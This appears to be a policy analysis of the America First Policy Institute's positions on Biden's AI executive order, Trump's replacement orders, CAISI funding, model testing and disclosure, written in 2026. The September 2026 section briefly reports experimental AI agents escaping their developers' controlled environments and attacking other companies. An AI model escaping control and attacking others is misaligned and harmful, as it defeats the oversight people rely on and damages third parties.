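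The first two tasks apply laws against discrimination that long predate the order. The third comes closer to what AFPI opposes, since a program can produce unequal outcomes without anyone intending to discriminate. Section 10.2 also asks for "diversity, inclusion, and accessibility best practices" in hiring AI staff for the government. AFPI can fairly say that the order pursued equity as a goal in its own right. But most of these tasks concern agencies, employers, landlords and lenders, so they are weak evidence that the order slowed AI model developers.

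AFPI uses none of these provisions as examples. In the March 2026 brief that praises the repeal of "DEI requirements", Mahmood complains about "DEI-infused" federal hiring but cites a document from 2021. His main example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which he criticizes for its guidance to developers on handling "harmful biases" against demographic groups, even unintended ones.

NIST published that framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order. Congress had asked for it in a law passed during Trump's first term, and companies do not have to follow it. In the order, Biden lists it among steps "that have already been taken". He extended it by directing NIST to write a companion for generative AI and the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into its infrastructure guidelines. Revoking the order did not withdraw the framework.

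The brief also presents the framework as an example of pressure on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests AI models. But the brief itself dates the center to 2024, after the framework came out.

Its other example is more closely connected to the order. A national security memorandum of October 2024 assigned the center voluntary safety testing, including tests for "discrimination and bias". Biden had called for that memorandum in section 4.8 of the order. There he asked for ways to manage military and intelligence uses of AI that may affect people's "rights or safety", but he did not mention discrimination.

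### What is known about innovation

All of these charges rest on the claim that the order held back American AI. The order was in force for 448 days, and no known study has measured its effect on investment, research or the release of new models.

Such a study would be hard to do because researchers would need to know how American AI would have developed without the order. Other countries make poor comparisons because few have companies that train models on this scale. Researchers could instead compare developers just above the reporting threshold with those just below it, but with at most 15 companies in the first group, chance differences between the groups would obscure any effect. The order also took effect during a boom that began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and growth from that boom could hide a moderate slowdown.

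The available figures show that the industry kept growing. Mehra cites more than $214 billion in AI revenue in the year after Biden signed the order as evidence that AI was not in short supply. That figure makes it difficult to argue that the order halted the industry, but revenue might have been higher without it. AFPI's agenda cites the surge in AI spending in the first half of 2025, after the order was revoked. But companies plan data centers well in advance, so they probably decided on some of that spending while the order was in force.

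A fair estimate would also include what the order did to help innovation. Biden told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, add at least four AI research institutes to the existing 25, and expand training programs to produce 500 new researchers by 2025. AFPI counts none of this in the order's favor. Research and training take years to produce results, and many of the costs that Chilson feared from new regulations would also have taken years to appear. Trump revoked the order before either could show up in the data.

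## What the institute supports in the order's place

### The replacement order

Trump's replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is far shorter than the one he revoked. Its six sections fit on two pages of the Federal Register, and none of them puts a duty on a private company.

In the policy statement, Trump gives "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as his reasons for seeking dominance in AI. The statement does not mention privacy, civil rights or consumer protection, each of which had its own section in the Biden order. In the introduction, Trump adds that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". But he kept Biden's definition of AI, which both orders take from the same statute and which Chilson had criticized as too broad.

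Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to immediately begin reviewing everything agencies had done under the Biden order. If an agency could not change an offending measure at once, it had to grant every exemption that existing rules allowed. The exemptions mattered for formal regulations, which agencies can usually repeal only after months of public notice and comment. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, had 60 days to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, on how agencies use and buy AI.

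Those memoranda are the only documents issued under the Biden order that Trump singled out for revision. They bind agencies, and affect AI companies only through government contracts.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, an analysis written the day after the signing, judged that agencies had essentially finished Biden's tasks, so the repeal itself "had little substantive impact". The reporting rule, which was still unfinished, was an important exception. The Council expected the practical changes to come from rewriting M-24-10.

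OMB issued its new version, M-25-21, in April 2025. It puts more weight on adopting AI quickly but keeps much of the earlier structure. As Mahmood explains in the March 2026 brief, each agency must appoint a chief AI officer and convene an AI governance board, and the officers sit on a council led by OMB. Section 10.1 of Biden's order had called for all three. Mahmood asks Congress to write them into law and credits the framework to the Trump administration.

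The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump unveiled on 23 July 2025, has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The plan goes beyond deregulation. Mahmood lists 15 tasks that it gives to CAISI, including evaluating leading models for chemical and biological risks, checking Chinese models for Communist Party bias, and helping developers guard against foreign and insider threats.

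### When the institute gave its approval

AFPI is not known to have commented on the replacement order in January 2025. Its recorded approval of Trump's AI policy begins in November of that year and mostly concerns later measures. AFPI described its agenda, when announcing it, as "in alignment with the work already begun by the Trump Administration". The agenda cites Trump's 2025 orders on biological research, AI exports and "woke" AI, but not the replacement order.

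Mahmood gave the clearest endorsement of the replacement order's content on 15 May 2026, when he quoted its policy statement in full and praised the administration for making AI dominance the "north star" of policy. He then argued that recent AI capabilities "demand a re-examination" of what dominance means for national security.

AFPI has sometimes attached conditions to its support. In Executive Order 14365, Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflict with American leadership and called on Congress to pass a national framework. Mahmood applauded the order. Five days later, Mahmood and Burtell urged the administration to be "judicious and exacting" in using lawsuits and funding conditions against states. They wanted it to act against laws like Colorado's but spare transparency and child-safety laws in Utah and Arkansas. When the White House published its proposals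 for federal legislation on 20 March 2026, *National Framework Will Help Ensure American AI Dominance* (Mahmood, 2026) welcomed them partly because they would "preserve key areas of state sovereignty".

### The two programs compared

AFPI has not published a single document setting out a replacement for the Biden order. The program in the table comes from the November 2025 agenda, the December 2025 paper and the March 2026 brief.

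| Subject | Biden order | AFPI's program |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government | Developers of the largest models must report training plans, security measures and test results | Companies may send CAISI confidential reports on AI development and competition |
| Disclosure to the public | No general duty on developers | Companies publish security incidents, evaluations and the value judgments built into their models |
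| Bias and equity | Agencies enforce discrimination law and pursue equity | Congress bars CAISI from DEI work |
| Children | Commerce studies ways to stop AI from generating child sexual abuse material | Companies verify ages, block harmful content and report dangerous conversations |
| Synthetic DNA | Recipients of federal research money buy only from suppliers that screen orders | Recipients buy only from suppliers that follow safety frameworks issued under Trump |
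| Agencies' own use of AI | Chief AI officers and governance boards, created by presidential order | The same officers and boards, established by statute |

The programs are closest on synthetic DNA and how agencies are run, and differ most on bias and companies' obligations to the public.

### Reports, tests and disclosure

AFPI supports voluntary government testing of AI models, and such testing was also voluntary under Biden. His order required developers to report their own safety tests, but it did not require them to let the government test their models. The AI Safety Institute used voluntary agreements in 2024 to arrange tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AFPI and Biden disagree about whether reporting should be compulsory.

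The America First Policy Institute is open to mandatory disclosure. Its agenda proposes that the government "require or incentivize" companies to publish significant security incidents, evaluations of their systems and the "subjective judgments" they build into a model's behavior. An incentive could be as small as a preference in government purchasing. By December, Mahmood and Burtell had dropped "or incentivize" and kept only "require". They also limited the evaluations to those of capabilities that may threaten national security.

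That brings the proposal close to section 4.2 of the Biden order, with its tests for security threats. AFPI's version would be stricter in one way, because companies would have to publish the information instead of giving it to the government in confidence. Publication lets customers and outside researchers check a company's claims, but it can also reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak.

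Mahmood and Burtell judge state laws by whether the laws "tell AI companies what values to embody or what outputs to produce". Biden's reporting requirement did neither, so it was acceptable by that standard, and AFPI would need another reason to call it burdensome.

The child-safety proposals go much further than disclosure. The America First Policy Institute wants to require chatbot providers and app stores to verify users' ages, and to prohibit chatbots from discussing sex, self-harm or suicide with minors. Companies would also have to detect dangerous conversations and report them to parents and the government. This would require monitoring children's chats, which raises privacy questions.

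The agenda sets no minimum size for the companies covered, so these duties could reach many more businesses than the few covered by Biden's reporting requirement. AFPI does not estimate their cost. It may be right that protecting children justifies the expense, but its agenda would not lighten regulation in every area.

### Equity and the "ideological filter"

To keep equity aims out of federal AI work, Mahmood wants Congress to bar CAISI from any DEI work, and proposes a similar ban for the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which studies how adversaries use new technology. Mahmood concedes that CAISI "has not worked on DEI initiatives", so the bans are a precaution against future presidents. If Congress defined DEI broadly, the ban might stop CAISI from measuring whether a model makes more errors for some groups than for others, which is a question of reliability as well as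 fairness.

AFPI wants the government to examine the values in AI models. Its agenda calls for tests that look for "woke ideology and CCP propaganda", and Mahmood and Burtell would use the results to guide federal purchasing. Mahmood's brief also praises the administration for changing procurement rules "to block ideologically biased AI products". Trump made that change in July 2025 with an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

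Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, describes the result as a "largely undefined" ideological filter. It argues that agencies may buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", but that nobody has said what counts as bias, so developers must guess. Google or Microsoft can absorb the legal risk, but a start-up may not be able to. Brookings also sees a threat to free speech and concludes that the policy is not deregulation.

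The order on "woke" AI applies to companies that want federal contracts. The comparison with censorship is less persuasive for that reason, since a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to control what companies sell to others. The point about regulation is harder for AFPI to answer, because a company seeking a federal contract now faces much the same pressure on its models' outputs that Mahmood and Burtell object to in Colorado's law, but from the opposite political direction.

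### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute during Biden's term to do the kind of testing that section 4 had assigned to NIST, though neither president's order names the institute. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in January 2025 that Trump had left its future open. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. According to Mahmood, Lutnick told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers, test for "demonstrable" national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and oppose unnecessary foreign regulation.

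Mahmood wants a much larger center and proposes giving CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. Even the lower figure is more than the $30 million CAISI had received in total since 2024. The center had no regular annual funding and employed 20 to 30 people full time. Britain had committed more than $330 million to its equivalent. The comparison with Britain is good evidence that CAISI is small, but it does not show how much money the center needs, and the brief does not break down the proposed sum.

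With that money, CAISI would help other agencies test and deploy AI, write technical standards and act as a "front door" for companies that want government help. It would also send national security leaders a quarterly report on international competition in AI, based partly on confidential information from developers. Biden's proposed reporting rule would also have collected information from companies every quarter, but they would have been legally required to provide it.

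Mahmood also asks for a statute, because CAISI exists only by executive decision and a later president could close it or change its mission. A House Science Committee bill text dated 22 June 2026 would move in that direction by establishing a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST to measure national and economic security risks. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter of the draft described efforts to secure more money for CAISI in the 2027 budget.

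### The June 2026 order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, reports that the White House had postponed a signing planned for 21 May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

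The National Security Agency administers the classified benchmarks for the tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier models, although CAISI already had agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI and xAI. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

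AFPI approved of the new order the same day. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, Mahmood (2026) commended Trump for ensuring that national security agencies could test the most powerful models "in a voluntary and timely manner". He added that the responsible offices now had to build the expertise and "testing apparatus" needed to make the framework effective.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House contrasted Trump's order with Biden's approach, which it called top-down, and said that Trump works "hand-in-hand with American industry". The contrast is accurate for legal compulsion, but Trump asked for more than Biden did in another respect. He wanted the government to have access to the model itself for up to a month before its public release.

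Some supporters of light regulation were wary. In the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), research director David McGarry praised Trump for rejecting an approval process like the one for new medicines. But he complained that the new order left agencies to decide which models it covered, how the review would work and how voluntary the review would really be. He noted that such discretion "was also a feature of former President Biden's AI policy".

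Chilson's warning about voluntary guidance also applies to Trump's order. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the voluntary framework "could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight", and advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. The ban on licensing gives companies some protection that Biden's order did not spell out. Still, AFPI's statement welcomed the framework without mentioning the risk that it might grow.

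### September 2026 and the bills in Congress

The America First Policy Institute became more concerned about dangerous AI during 2026. On 11 September it published a report on experimental agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped their developers' controlled environments between April and August and attacked at least ten other companies. Four days later it released a statement by Faulkender on protecting American leadership while addressing "legitimate national-security risks through existing authorities".

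"Existing authorities" means powers the government already has, so the phrase suggests reluctance to create new ones. AFPI's summary of the statement does not list these existing powers. Taken literally, the term includes the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used.

AFPI is not known to have responded to the federal AI bills before Congress in autumn 2026. One was the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for offering uniform transparency and safety standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". AFPI might support such a bill because it asked for a national transparency standard in December 2025, but its September preference for existing powers suggests it might not.

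### Is the institute consistent?

On a sympathetic reading, AFPI's program is consistent with its criticism of Biden, because it objected to forcing developers to report to the government and to using AI policy to promote equity, but never to government testing. The timing supports this reading. AFPI called for funding CAISI in the same agenda in which it first criticized the order, so it did not switch from opposing government testing under Biden to supporting it under Trump.

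This explanation accounts for AFPI's objection to ideology better than its objection to compulsion. AFPI would compel companies to verify ages, monitor chatbots and publish security incidents. It also supports strong measures against a developer that limits military use of its models. On 28 August 2026 it criticized a federal court for setting aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. None of AFPI's known criticism of the Biden order concerns the limits of presidential power, though it addresses many of its proposals to Congress and could argue that Congress, not the president, should impose duties on companies.

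AFPI could be criticized more harshly for condemning an order that began much of what it wants. Chief AI officers, DNA screening and shared computing for researchers were all in Biden's text, and CAISI grew out of the work he gave to NIST. This overlap does not make AFPI inconsistent, since someone can value parts of an order with more than 100 actions and still support its revocation. However, AFPI has never said which parts it thought worth keeping. The revocation withdrew presidential backing from every part, and AFPI has since asked Congress to give several of them a firmer legal basis than Biden did.
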